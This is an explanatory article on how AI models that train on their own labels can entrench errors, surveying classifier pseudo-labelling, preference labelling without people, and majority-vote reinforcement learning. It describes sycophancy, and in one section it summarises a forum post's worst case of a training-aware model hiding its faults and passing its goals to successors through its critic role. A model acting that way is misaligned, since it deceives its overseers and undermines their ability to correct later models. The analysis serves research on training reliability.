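# Confirmation bias and error entrenchment when AI models train on their own labels

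## How a model is trained on its own labels, and why preferences are a hard case

Self-training is a group of machine-learning methods in which a model learns from answers that it, or an earlier copy of it, produced. Engineers first used it on classifiers, programs that sort things into categories such as "spam" and "not spam", because examples were plentiful but paying people to label them was expensive. Developers now also apply it to large language models, for example to decide which of two chatbot replies is better without asking a person. Research on classifiers found that a model that learns from its own answers also learns from its own mistakes. Researchers disagree about how far this problem extends to a language model whose judgements all agree with one another.

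### Labels, preference pairs and reward models

A label is the answer that goes with a training example. A photograph might be labelled "cat", and a worked maths solution might be labelled "correct" or "incorrect". A gold label is one that comes from a trusted source outside the model, such as an answer key or a careful expert.

A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text, not yet to act as an assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the name George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The model produces the right name, but it has not been trained to answer a question and stop.

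Much of the later training uses preference pairs. A preference pair is one prompt with two replies and a label that marks one reply as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, *r*, as a score. For each pair the training minimises

−log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when the chosen reply outscores the rejected one by a wide margin and large when the scores come out the wrong way round. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the label was right. Swap "chosen" and "rejected" by mistake and the training pushes just as hard in the opposite direction. Developers then use the reward model to train the assistant: the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training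 makes high-scoring replies more likely. A bias in the pairs can therefore pass into the reward model and from there into the chatbot.

### The self-training loop

*Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the classifier methods, describes the basic procedure. The developer starts with a small set of examples with gold labels and a much larger set without labels, and trains a first model on the small set. That model then predicts labels, called pseudo-labels, for the rest. The developer keeps the pseudo-labels in which the model is most confident, adds them to the training set as if they were correct, and trains a new model on the combined set. The cycle repeats until no unlabelled examples remain or no prediction is confident enough to keep. In the survey's version, a weight controls how much the pseudo-labels count relative to the gold ones.

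The selection step matters because, as Amini and colleagues note, if the first model labelled everything at once, retraining would produce a classifier that performs the same as the first. Keeping only the confident predictions assumes that the model makes most of its mistakes on borderline examples, where its confidence is low. A low confidence threshold lets in more wrong labels. A very high one relies heavily on the confidence score, which can be wrong because the first model learned from so few examples. The same model produces both the labels and the scores used to filter them. When a wrong label gets through, the next model learns from it and may produce more like it, which the survey describes as a snowball effect.

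Machine-learning researchers call the result confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe a network that trains on its own incorrect predictions, grows more confident in them and then tends to resist change. In psychology, the term means people's tendency to seek out and interpret evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. The machine version requires no belief or motive. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a bus a 70 per cent chance of showing a truck. The loop records "truck" as the label, and retraining on it might raise the figure to 85 per cent, so the wrong label clears the confidence threshold more easily in the next round.

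An error is entrenched when further self-training strengthens it or leaves it in place. Entrenchment is a broader term than confirmation bias because it includes errors that persist even if they become no more common and the model grows no more confident in them.

### A preference label without a person

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) gives an example from Alpaca, a collection of user requests that each come with two assistant replies. The user asks for a sudoku puzzle of medium difficulty. In reply A, the assistant says the puzzle is done and attached. In reply B, it explains that a sudoku has 81 squares in a 9 by 9 grid and starts to describe how to fill it in. Neither reply contains a puzzle. This is fairly common in preference data, where, as Lambert notes, the "chosen" reply is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

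To get a label without a person, the developer turns the comparison into a claim, "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and has the model judge it true or false. The model also judges the reverse claim. The two claims can't both be true, so if the model accepts both, one verdict must be discarded.

This rule removes contradictions, but it does not determine which reply is better, because "A beats B" and "B beats A" are each consistent on their own. The choice depends on how well each fits the model's verdicts on other pairs. If those verdicts mostly favour replies that are honest about what they deliver, a verdict for B fits, since A claims to attach something it has not attached, but a verdict for A would fit just as coherently if they mostly favour short, cheerful replies. A reward model is then trained on the surviving verdicts as though a person had given them. Internal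 coherence maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues, systematically searches for a set of verdicts that fit together in this way.

The classifier loop always has some gold labels in it to pull against the wrong ones. Here there may be none at all.

### Why developers want such labels

Cost is the plainest reason. Lambert puts one human preference label at about a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, against less than a cent for a label from a strong model. He adds a rule of thumb about quality: human preference data is noisy but has low bias, while machine-made preference data has little noise and high bias. A model makes fewer random slips than a tired annotator, and its faults are more likely to be systematic. One that researchers have measured is self-preference, the tendency of a model acting as judge to favour its own output. (The human half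 of the rule deserves some caution, since a group of annotators can lean the same way too.)

A more serious reason is that people cannot reliably judge work beyond their own skill. Wen and colleagues tested this by asking five human annotators which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was by a woman. The annotators got about 60 per cent right on the test examples. A model that trained on its own labels reached about 80 per cent, level with one that trained on gold labels. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent with the rule that A and B cannot both win, yet about 40 per cent of them were wrong. Guessing gender from prose is very different from checking a proof or a large piece of software, and the researchers picked the task because models are unusually good at it. They could also check the labels because the bloggers had stated their gender. In the cases that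 worry developers most, there may be no answer key to show that the people were wrong.

Labeling preferences is hard for reasons beyond skill. An arithmetic problem has an answer whether or not anyone has worked it out, but it is unclear what an answer key for "which reply is better" would contain. For the Alpaca test set, Wen and colleagues used the majority verdict of four people as the gold label. Lambert points out that people's preferences drift with experience, can shift while they label many examples in a row, and are affected by how an interface displays the options. A reward model reduces all of this to one number.

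Developers would like a record of what people would want after they had time to reflect, check the facts, and weigh a pleasant reply against a useful one, but no such record exists. A maths model that disagrees with the answer key is almost always wrong, whereas if a model and annotators disagree about which of two replies is better, either could be wrong. This makes a coherent set of model verdicts attractive as a substitute and very hard to check.

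### What kinds of error are at stake

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives the example of a user who thinks the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, because dividing 56 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14, and asks whether that is right. The correct answer is 7, but a sycophantic assistant confirms the 14. If a model with this fault also makes the preference labels, it may mark the confirming reply as better, and the next model learns from that label.

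Base models learn to predict what people write, and people often repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that humans use only ten per cent of their brains.

A persona quirk is a stable taste or manner that nobody asked for in a model's assistant character. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in metaphors. The company traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures. Self-training did not start the quirk, but developers reused some of the model's own outputs as training examples, and OpenAI describes the result as a feedback loop that strengthened the habit.

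A stable error is a wrong answer to one question that the model repeats across samples and rewordings. A shared error is a fault that recurs in the same direction across many different questions. An error can have either property without the other. If a model gives the same wrong date for an obscure treaty however the user phrases the question, the error is stable, but it has no bearing on other questions. Mistakes like this, which are specific to single questions and have no common direction, are scattered errors. By contrast, a model might pick the longer of two good replies 55 times in 100. Its choice on any single pair can change from one sample to the next, so the error is unstable. But over ten thousand pairs its choices consistently favour length, so the error is shared.

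Random and systematic label errors affect training differently because each update to a model's parameters combines the effects of many examples. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested this on maths answers from a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They computed the update that correct labels would give, then corrupted about a fifth of the labels. When they flipped labels at random, the update still pointed in the correct direction on average. Its cosine with the correct update, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed at 1 within error. When they flipped the same fraction by a single rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right, the cosine fell to 0.29. With about 31 per cent of labels flipped by this rule, it was slightly negative, so the model would have moved away from the right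 answers.

The random errors cancelled out, while the rule-based ones added up. The experiment deliberately corrupted gold labels and measured the direction of an update, not the result of a long training run. Still, it shows that the same number of wrong labels can be nearly harmless or ruinous, depending on whether the errors share a direction.

Sycophancy is almost by definition an error shared across questions, and the goblins were one too, since they turned up in answers on unrelated subjects. A misconception may well be stable across answers to one question, but it is harder to say whether different misconceptions also push answers in the same direction across questions.

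### Two opposed views and a conditional one

On one view, self-training entrenches errors. All the information in the labels comes from the model, so where its judgement is wrong, training rewards the wrong judgement. Filtering the labels for consistency makes this worse, because errors the model makes consistently pass the filter and then look reliable. A model can be consistently sycophantic, for example, and Africa and Mani make the general point that consistency is not the same as correctness.

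Wen and colleagues take the opposite view, that searching for a coherent set of labels recovers what the model learned in pretraining. They claim that pretraining gives the model rich representations of ideas such as truthfulness and helpfulness, which its unprompted answers express badly. Correct labels should be easy to predict from one another because they all reflect the same idea, while a stray mistake should be hard to predict from the rest. On this account, the search corrects errors, including those it made early on.

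Much of the disagreement is about which criterion the verdicts consistently follow. It could be helpfulness, or something that matches helpfulness on most pairs, as in the sudoku case.

Some researchers hold a conditional view, in which the outcome depends on the kind of error. Africa and Mani expect training for consistency to suppress faults that vary with the wording or the sampling, and to amplify those that are stable. Wilson and colleagues focus on whether errors share a direction across questions, and expect scattered errors to cancel out however often they occur. Both accounts predict trouble from sycophancy that is stable and shared across questions. They differ on the treaty date, where the model's steady agreement with itself could reinforce the mistake by Africa and Mani's reasoning, but the other questions in the batch would outweigh it by Wilson and colleagues'.

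## The warning from classifiers that learned their own mistakes

The view that self-training entrenches errors comes from work on classifiers, although the early papers were mostly reassuring. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern that appears at random. If a teacher told it when the pattern had appeared, the machine converged to the best possible detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output. This version settled on a slightly worse detector, but he calculated that it would perform almost as well in any practical case.

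*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) applied the self-training loop to language, to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "plant" the living thing and "plant" the factory. Yarowsky started with 7,538 unlabelled passages containing "plant". He labelled those that also contained "life" as the living sense and those that contained "manufacturing" as the factory sense. These made up about 2 per cent of the collection. A classifier trained on them learned further clues, such as "animal" and "employee", and the loop continued from there. The system averaged 96.5 per cent accuracy over twelve words, with some help from the rule that a word rarely changes sense within one document. The same kind of classifier trained on hand labels, without that rule, averaged 96.1 per cent.

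Yarowsky thought the process mostly corrected itself. Language is redundant, so a passage with one misleading clue usually has several good ones. A passage also lost its label if the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. But he warned that certain strong clues "may become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class". To dislodge them, he occasionally widened the window of surrounding text and randomly varied the threshold.

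His results for "sake", one of his twelve words, show how much the starting seeds matter. The word can mean a benefit or a drink. Starting from two seed words gave 59.6 per cent accuracy, well below the 82.8 per cent from always guessing the more common sense. Starting with seeds from a dictionary definition gave 95.8 per cent.

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied the idea to deep neural networks. At every update, the network treats its most probable class for each unlabelled image as the true label and trains on it. On handwritten digits, this cut the error from 8.57 to 5.03 per cent with 600 gold labels, and from 21.89 to 16.15 per cent with 100. Lee gave the pseudo-labels no weight at first and increased it slowly, because too much weight disturbs training even on the gold labels.

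Lee attributed the gain to a drop in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the network's predictions are. The method lowers entropy on the unlabelled images, to about a fifth of its former value in the 600-label experiment. This helps if images of the same class form clusters with few images between them, because a network that makes confident predictions for nearly every image will tend to have its class boundaries in those sparse regions. But the data may not be clustered this way, and entropy falls just as readily when the network's predictions become confident but wrong.

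### Why a wrong answer can be a resting point

Take a classifier with two classes. Let *z* be its raw score for an example and *p* = σ(*z*) the probability it gives to class 1, where σ is the same squeezing function as in the reward-model formula. A hard pseudo-label *ŷ* is 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 otherwise. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

−*ŷ* log *p* − (1 − *ŷ*) log(1 − *p*),

and its slope with respect to *z* is simply *p* − *ŷ*. Training moves *z* in the direction that lowers the loss. If *p* is 0.7, the pseudo-label is 1, the slope is −0.3 and the score goes up. If *p* is 0.3, the pseudo-label is 0, the slope is 0.3 and the score goes down. Either way the example moves further from one half, on whichever side it started. The true label appears nowhere in the calculation.

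For the photograph of a bus that a classifier took for a truck with 70 per cent confidence, this means a push of 0.3 towards "truck". The push falls to 0.15 at 85 per cent confidence and 0.01 at 99 per cent. It shrinks towards zero as the model approaches certainty, and training stops changing the model. The same happens with any set of labels that the model can fit with confidence, whether they are right or wrong.

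A gold label has the opposite effect. The label "bus" on the same photograph pushes with a force of 0.7 at the start and 0.99 once the model is almost certain of "truck". Gold labels therefore act most strongly on confident mistakes, provided that someone labels that photograph or a very similar one.

A soft pseudo-label keeps the model's probability *p* instead of rounding it to 0 or 1. The slope is then *p* − *p* = 0, so training on that label doesn't change the model. In *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, Takahashi (2026) notes that the old classifier as a whole already minimises the loss unless the loss includes an extra penalty, so retraining can return the same classifier with the same mistakes.

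All this treats each example separately. In a real model the examples share parameters, so training on the neighbours of a wrongly labelled example can correct the model's prediction for it, which is how self-training can improve a model.

A crude spam filter that counts exclamation marks shows both outcomes. Suppose six ordinary emails contain 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 exclamation marks, and four spam emails contain 8, 9, 10 and 11. The developer has gold labels for just two of them, the ordinary email with 1 mark and the spam with 8. The first classifier puts its boundary midway between those two, at 4.5, so it misclassifies only the ordinary email with 5 marks.

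The filter now labels all ten emails and retrains on its own labels until the fit stops improving. The closest emails with opposite labels have 4 and 5 marks, so the new boundary goes midway between them, at 4.5 again, and stays there in every later round. The gold labels don't move it, because a boundary at 4.5 classifies both of those emails correctly. Only the filter's confidence changes. If its probability of spam for an email with *x* marks is σ(*w*(*x* − 4.5)), then it labels the 5-mark email spam with 62 per cent confidence when the steepness *w* is 1, 88 per cent when it is 4, and 99 per cent when it is 10.

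Suppose instead that the filter refreshes its labels after every small step, as Lee's network did. With the steepness held at 0.5, the ordinary emails crowded just left of the boundary outweigh the thinly spread emails on the right, so the boundary moves past 5 and settles at about 6.65, in the wide gap, with all ten emails classified correctly. If the only change is to hold the steepness at 1, so that the filter is more confident when it starts learning from its own labels, the boundary stalls near 4.8 and the mistake remains.

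### The image experiments

Arazo and colleagues measured the effect on four image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same number in a hundred classes. SVHN has 73,257 training images of digits, and Mini-ImageNet has a hundred classes of higher-resolution images. They hid most of the labels, keeping between 250 and 10,000 depending on the collection. After a short warm-up on the gold labels, the network trained on its own soft pseudo-labels and updated them after each pass through the data. The researchers compared four versions of this loop on the CIFAR collections to isolate the causes of error. The figures are percentages of validation images the network misclassified.

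| Version | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| With at least 16 gold labels per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, even the naive loop did well. A network trained on the gold labels alone, with no self-training, had a test error of 19.26 per cent. With 500 labels, the gold-only network had an error of 43.64 per cent and the naive loop 52.44, so the extra 40,000-odd photographs seem to have done harm. (The comparison is a little rough, because the two figures come from different images and the gold-only network had some extra safeguards against overfitting.)

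The researchers also found that during training the network became much more certain about the images it got wrong, as expected from the gradient argument.

Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent truck gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 truck". The network can no longer fit each pseudo-label exactly, so its predictions stay less confident, as with the shallow curve in the spam example.

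Training uses batches of 100 images, so when only 500 images in the collection have gold labels, a typical batch contains one gold label and about 99 pseudo-labels. Requiring at least 16 gold labels per batch reduces this imbalance by making the network return to the same trusted images again and again. But raising the minimum to 64 increased the error with 500 labels again, to 19.40 per cent.

In a side experiment, training failed even with both repairs in place. The training loss also contained a term that rewards certainty and another that discourages the network from putting every image into one class. When Arazo and colleagues raised the certainty term to five times its usual weight and cut the other to an eighth of its usual weight, the error with 500 labels reached 83.96 per cent, close to the 90 per cent expected from random guessing among ten classes.

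Most of this paper describes a fix that worked, though people cite it for its warning. With dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and more varied versions of the images, the test error fell to 8.80 per cent with 500 labels and was 9.37 per cent with 250. In most of the comparisons, the corrected self-labelling method did better than the popular alternative at the time, which was to train a network to give the same answer to altered copies of an image.

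### Few labels, lopsided classes and wrong assumptions

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, found that the damage comes on suddenly rather than gradually as labels become scarce. They tested FlexMatch, a later and stronger method, on a toy problem of two interlocking crescents of points. The pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 gold labels per crescent, but clearly less accurate with 2. FlexMatch showed a similar sudden drop on CIFAR-10.

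They also looked at when the damage happens. In the toy problem, the method made most of its corrections in the first 25 of 200 training steps, and after that it could only slightly repair its wrong labels. The researchers then gave it better labels, obtained by clustering the points, for five epochs (passes through the data) at a time. This helped most at the start of training and less at each later point they tried. They explain that a model trained on wrong labels early on keeps fitting them for the rest of training.

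Later methods need fewer gold labels. Some reached good accuracy on standard image collections with four per class, where 25 or more had been usual. Wen, Pizarro and Williams took the first pseudo-labels from features that a network had learned without any labels, which improved accuracy by 7 per cent on average across four collections.

Unequal classes cause a different problem, which recent theory describes more exactly. Takahashi studied the simplest case that still behaves like real data, in which a linear classifier separates two round clouds of examples in a space with very many dimensions. After a first round on gold labels, the classifier trains on a fresh batch of unlabelled examples each round. The analysis uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations closely matched its results.

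A linear classifier has a direction, along which it compares examples, and an offset, which fixes where on that line the boundary falls. Let *M* be the squared cosine of the angle between the classifier's direction and the best one, so that *M* = 1 means a perfect aim. For a long run of very small updates with soft labels, Takahashi derives

d*M*/d*t* = *C* · *M*(1 − *M*),

where *C* is positive under an assumption that seems natural for a sensible loss. If *M* starts anywhere above zero, it grows until it reaches 1. A poor first classifier still ends up with the right direction, as long as it was slightly better than useless. In this setting the updates draw a signal from the data with almost no noise. It is the clearest case in the classifier literature of a loop that removes its own early mistakes, and it shows that the gradient argument does not settle the matter on its own.

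Each round includes a small penalty on large weights to keep the classifier from standing still. The penalty shrinks the weights round after round but does not apply to the offset. In the version of the problem that Takahashi could solve in closed form, the weights shrink to zero while the offset settles at a nonzero value. Eventually the offset outweighs the contribution of any example's features, and the classifier gives every example the same label. This does not happen when the classes are equal in size, because the best offset is then zero. Otherwise, the best compromise is to stop the loop before the direction has fully improved, and the result is worse than training on true labels.

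Two changes nearly closed that gap, even when one class made up only a fifth of the data. The first makes the labels gradually harder over the rounds, which counteracts the shrinking of the weights. The second freezes the offset at its value after the first round, so later rounds don't change this part of the classifier, which came from gold labels.

Unlabelled data can also do harm when the model makes a wrong assumption about what the classes look like. A 2003 analysis of mixture models, which treat the data as a blend of overlapping clusters, showed that unlabelled examples can raise a classifier's error even where more gold labels would have lowered it. The cause is bias, an error that more data does not average out.

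Suppose a developer uses a two-cluster model to separate favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones. Trained on only a few hundred gold labels, the model splits the reviews roughly by opinion. But reviews of novels and reviews of saucepans may differ far more in vocabulary than favourable and unfavourable ones do. If the developer adds a hundred thousand unlabelled reviews, the split that best fits all the data may be the one that separates novels from saucepans. The additional data then makes the model more precise about product type instead of opinion.

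### The usual remedies and the errors that pass them

Engineers have several standard defences against confirmation bias, and they catch different mistakes.

A confidence threshold catches borderline mistakes. If the spam filter ignores its own labels for emails within one mark of the boundary, the emails with 4 and 5 marks drop out of the training data. The boundary then moves to 5.5, halfway between the nearest remaining emails, which have 3 and 8 marks, and the filter classifies the 5-mark email correctly. Takahashi found that this kind of selection helps a great deal over a few rounds but makes little difference over many.

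If a batch of birthday greetings arrives with ten exclamation marks each, the filter places them deep in spam territory with near-total confidence, even though they are ordinary emails. They pass any threshold that real spam would pass. A stricter threshold makes matters worse, because it removes the borderline emails but keeps the greetings, which then make up a larger share of what the filter learns from. Confidence measures how far an example lies from the boundary, so it can't be used to detect that exclamation marks are the wrong thing to count.

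Soft labels and mixup limit the damage from mistakes the model makes with low confidence. An email labelled "62 per cent spam" has less influence than one labelled "spam", and its label can still change later. These methods help very little with the greetings, because a label of "99 per cent spam" is almost the same as a hard label.

Averaging removes intermittent mistakes but not consistent ones. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, a network trains on a consensus of its own predictions from different epochs. Arazo and colleagues describe a later variant that uses a separate teacher network, whose parameters are a running average of the student's. If the student labels a photograph a bus in one epoch and a truck in the next, the average favors neither label strongly, so the student is not trained toward its latest guess. If the student labels it a truck in every epoch,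 the average is also a truck, even if that label is wrong.

Co-training can correct some confident mistakes by using two classifiers that rely on different evidence about the same example and learn from each other's labels. One spam filter might count exclamation marks while another uses only the sender's history. If the first marked an old friend's birthday greeting as spam because of its exclamation marks, the second filter's label could correct it. This works only if the two make different mistakes. When both networks have to use the same images, engineers must create the difference artificially. Arazo and colleagues describe one such method, which trains two networks to agree in general but to respond differently to images altered to fool them.

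The case closest to preference labels comes from merging databases. Ding, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Confirmation Bias*, matched entries that refer to the same thing in two large collections of facts, one in Chinese and one in English. They sorted the wrong pseudo-labels into conflicts, where the model had matched one entry to several others, and clean mismatches, where it had matched an entry to a single wrong one. With naive pseudo-labelling, both kinds of error increased over the rounds, even as the number of correct matches grew.

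Ding and colleagues then required every entry to have exactly one partner. This removed all the conflicts but could not remove the clean mismatches, because wrong pairs can also satisfy the rule. To reduce those mismatches, they trained several models in parallel and kept only the matches on which all of them agreed. The number fell significantly but not to zero. Similarly, the rule that reply A and reply B cannot both be better than each other can remove contradictory judgments, but not wrong judgments that are consistent with each other.

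Of these defences, only gold labels add information about which answers are correct, and they help only with the kinds of examples they cover. A hundred gold-labelled messages with no birthday greetings among them would leave the spam filter as it was. The other methods rely on mistakes being low-confidence, unstable or different from one model to the next. Theorists later proved that wrong pseudo-labels can be corrected if enough neighbouring examples are labelled correctly, but a group of similar examples that share the same wrong label does not have such neighbours.

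### How the warning reached language models

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, applied this history to language models. It responded to several 2022 papers in which AI companies began training language models on feedback from language models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies, and also chooses the better of two replies to produce preference labels. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, a model answers the same question many times and trains on the answers that most of its attempts agree on.

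The writer argues that training a model on its own outputs could amplify its faults, whether in skill or alignment. As precedents, the post cites the 2003 study of mixture models by Cozman and colleagues and the image experiments by Arazo and colleagues. The writer reports no experiments on language models and admits that those published by then had found more benefit than harm.

The closest thing to direct evidence is a passage that the post quotes from the Constitutional AI paper. Anthropic's researchers read samples from their largest model and found that its criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised replies were generally more harmless than the originals. The post's writer suspects that Anthropic noticed a problem and did not worry about it much. However, the passage also counts against the warning, because the faulty criticisms led to better replies and their errors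 did not carry through.

The writer's worst case is a model with long-term goals that understands it is in training, hides its faults and uses its role as critic to pass its goals on to the next model. The classifier research has no bearing on this case, because a spam filter can become more confident in its mistakes without having goals. For safety, the writer suggests that models write criticisms to help people judge, and that a person makes the final judgement.

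The comparison between classifiers and language models is imperfect because a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before it labels anything. The networks in the image experiments began with little more than a few hundred labelled photographs, so many of their first pseudo-labels were wrong. If early labels matter as much as Wen, Pizarro and Williams found, the language model's better start is a real advantage. However, it mainly reduces the number of uncertain guesses. The remaining mistakes are more likely to be ones the model makes with confidence, such as a misconception it picked up from thousands of web pages. If most of its attempts at a question repeat the misconception, a rule that keeps the majority answer will keep the misconception too.

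## Language models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer

Since 2025 several research groups have used the majority rule as a reward throughout training. The model answers a question many times and earns a point for each attempt that matches its most common answer. When the question comes up again, the updated model makes new attempts, which are put to a new vote. This is the strongest modern case for the entrenchment view, because the mathematics is simple enough to work by hand. Most of the experiments also used maths problems with known answers, so the researchers could compare the reward with the correct answers throughout training, although the model never saw those answers.

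### How the reward works

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a widely used version, test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the general name for the write-and-score cycle that developers run with a reward model. For maths, a fixed rule usually does the scoring, by comparing the final answer with an answer key. Zuo and colleagues replaced the key with a vote:

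1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and counts how often each answer occurs.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Each solution that ends in that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other solution gets 0.
5. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the rewarded solutions become more likely. (To save computing, this step uses only 32 of the 64.)

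Suppose that five of eight solutions give 14 as the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and three give the correct answer, 7. The five wrong solutions each earn a point and the other three earn nothing. The "majority" answer only needs more votes than any other answer, so on a hard problem it may win with a tenth of them.

The method is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions, without the answers. This training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The same model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier problems, but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions.

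### Why the leading answer pulls ahead

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this reward does to a single question. They start from a standard objective, in which training looks for the new model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, current model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the current ones. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The best solution to this trade-off is to multiply the current probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

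With a majority-vote reward, *r* is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for all others. The majority answer's probability therefore gets multiplied by e^(1/β) before rescaling, while the others stay as they were. If the majority answer has probability *p* now, its new probability is

*p*′ = *p* e^(1/β) / (*p* e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

Dividing *p*′ by 1 − *p*′ removes the denominator and leaves

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = e^(1/β) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

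Each idealised update thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). As in the classifier calculation, the formula does not depend on which answer is correct.

A model might give one particular wrong answer to a question 40 per cent of the time, the right answer 35 per cent, and other answers 25 per cent. If β is 1, each update multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

| | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | All other answers |
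|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After 1 update | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| After 2 updates | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| After 3 updates | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The right answer's probability shrinks at the same rate as those of the stray answers, so the ratio between them stays at 7 to 5. If the 40 per cent answer had been right, it would have risen to 93 per cent in the same way. Researchers call this sharpening, because it moves probability towards answers the model was already most likely to give. It helps on questions where the most likely answer is right and does harm where it is wrong.

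He and colleagues prove that if the process continues, the majority answer's probability approaches 1. Near the end, each idealised update shrinks the remaining gap to 1 by a factor of e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 in the example. The proof assumes that every update makes real progress, which is fairly safe, and that the majority answer never changes. Much of the argument over entrenchment depends on whether the second assumption holds.

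The formula predicts the direction of change more reliably than the rate. A real training step goes only part of the way to the ideal update, and He and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their default runs. The formula also measures movement from the current model, so the starting point moves with each update. If the penalty were tied to the original model instead, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 64 per cent. In practice, developers set β far too low for that to help. He and colleagues tried 0.005, which makes the multiplier e^200, and found that it delayed the model's eventual collapse by only about 40 steps.

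They checked the theorem on four MATH-500 problems, training on one at a time and drawing 1,024 samples for every vote. The most common answer to each problem began with between 7 and 15 per cent of the samples. After 50 steps, the same answer was still the most common on all four problems, with between 98.5 and 99.8 per cent.

A second test used 25 problems, again one at a time, with a related reward that favours solutions the model gives a high probability. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it initially preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

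### A race between close answers

With 1,024 samples, the vote nearly always picks the model's most likely answer. The main runs by He and colleagues used eight, and chance can easily change the result of such a small vote. In the 40-to-35 example, the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one in about 36 per cent of eight-sample votes, and the two tie in another 16 per cent. The right answer still comes out ahead about 30 per cent of the time with 64 samples, but only about 3 per cent with 1,024. When two answers start close together, the first few votes may therefore reward either of them, and the majority can change.

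Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how such a race ends. Let ζ be the gap between the two leading answers, measured as the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. For 40 and 35 per cent it is about 0.13. Let η be the effective size of a training step. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own separate parameter, the runner-up wins with a probability close to

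P(*Y* > ζ / (*s*√η)),

where *Y* is a random number from the standard bell curve and *s* measures the accumulated noise of the votes, with early votes counting most. The approximation becomes exact as the steps become very small. Larger steps give luck more influence: if the step size quadruples, a given lead counts for only half as much. Answers well behind the two leaders almost never win.

In a real network the answers share parameters, so when training makes the less likely answers even less likely, it can also lower the probability of one of the two most likely answers. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured, before training, how strongly the parameters linked the different answers to each question. They used these measurements to simulate the training and recorded their predictions before the real runs began.

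The researchers tested three models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, each on 500 multiple-choice questions with ten options, and counted a question as locked in when one option reached 95 per cent. Their predictions had Brier scores of about 0.12 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is perfect. These scores were 0.057 to 0.084 lower than those of a statistical model they fitted afterwards to the actual outcomes. They also kept some sets of questions in training for 300 steps to see whether another option would overtake a locked-in answer, and this happened to none of the 1,792 such answers.

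For the smaller Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. Chance in the early votes can move the model to the right answer on some of these, but it can just as easily move the model to a wrong answer where the right one had a narrow lead, because the law contains no term for correctness. The experiments used only one-letter answers and no KL penalty. The predictions were somewhat overconfident for the two smaller models and underconfident for the largest, so they are better for ranking questions by risk than for estimating exact odds.

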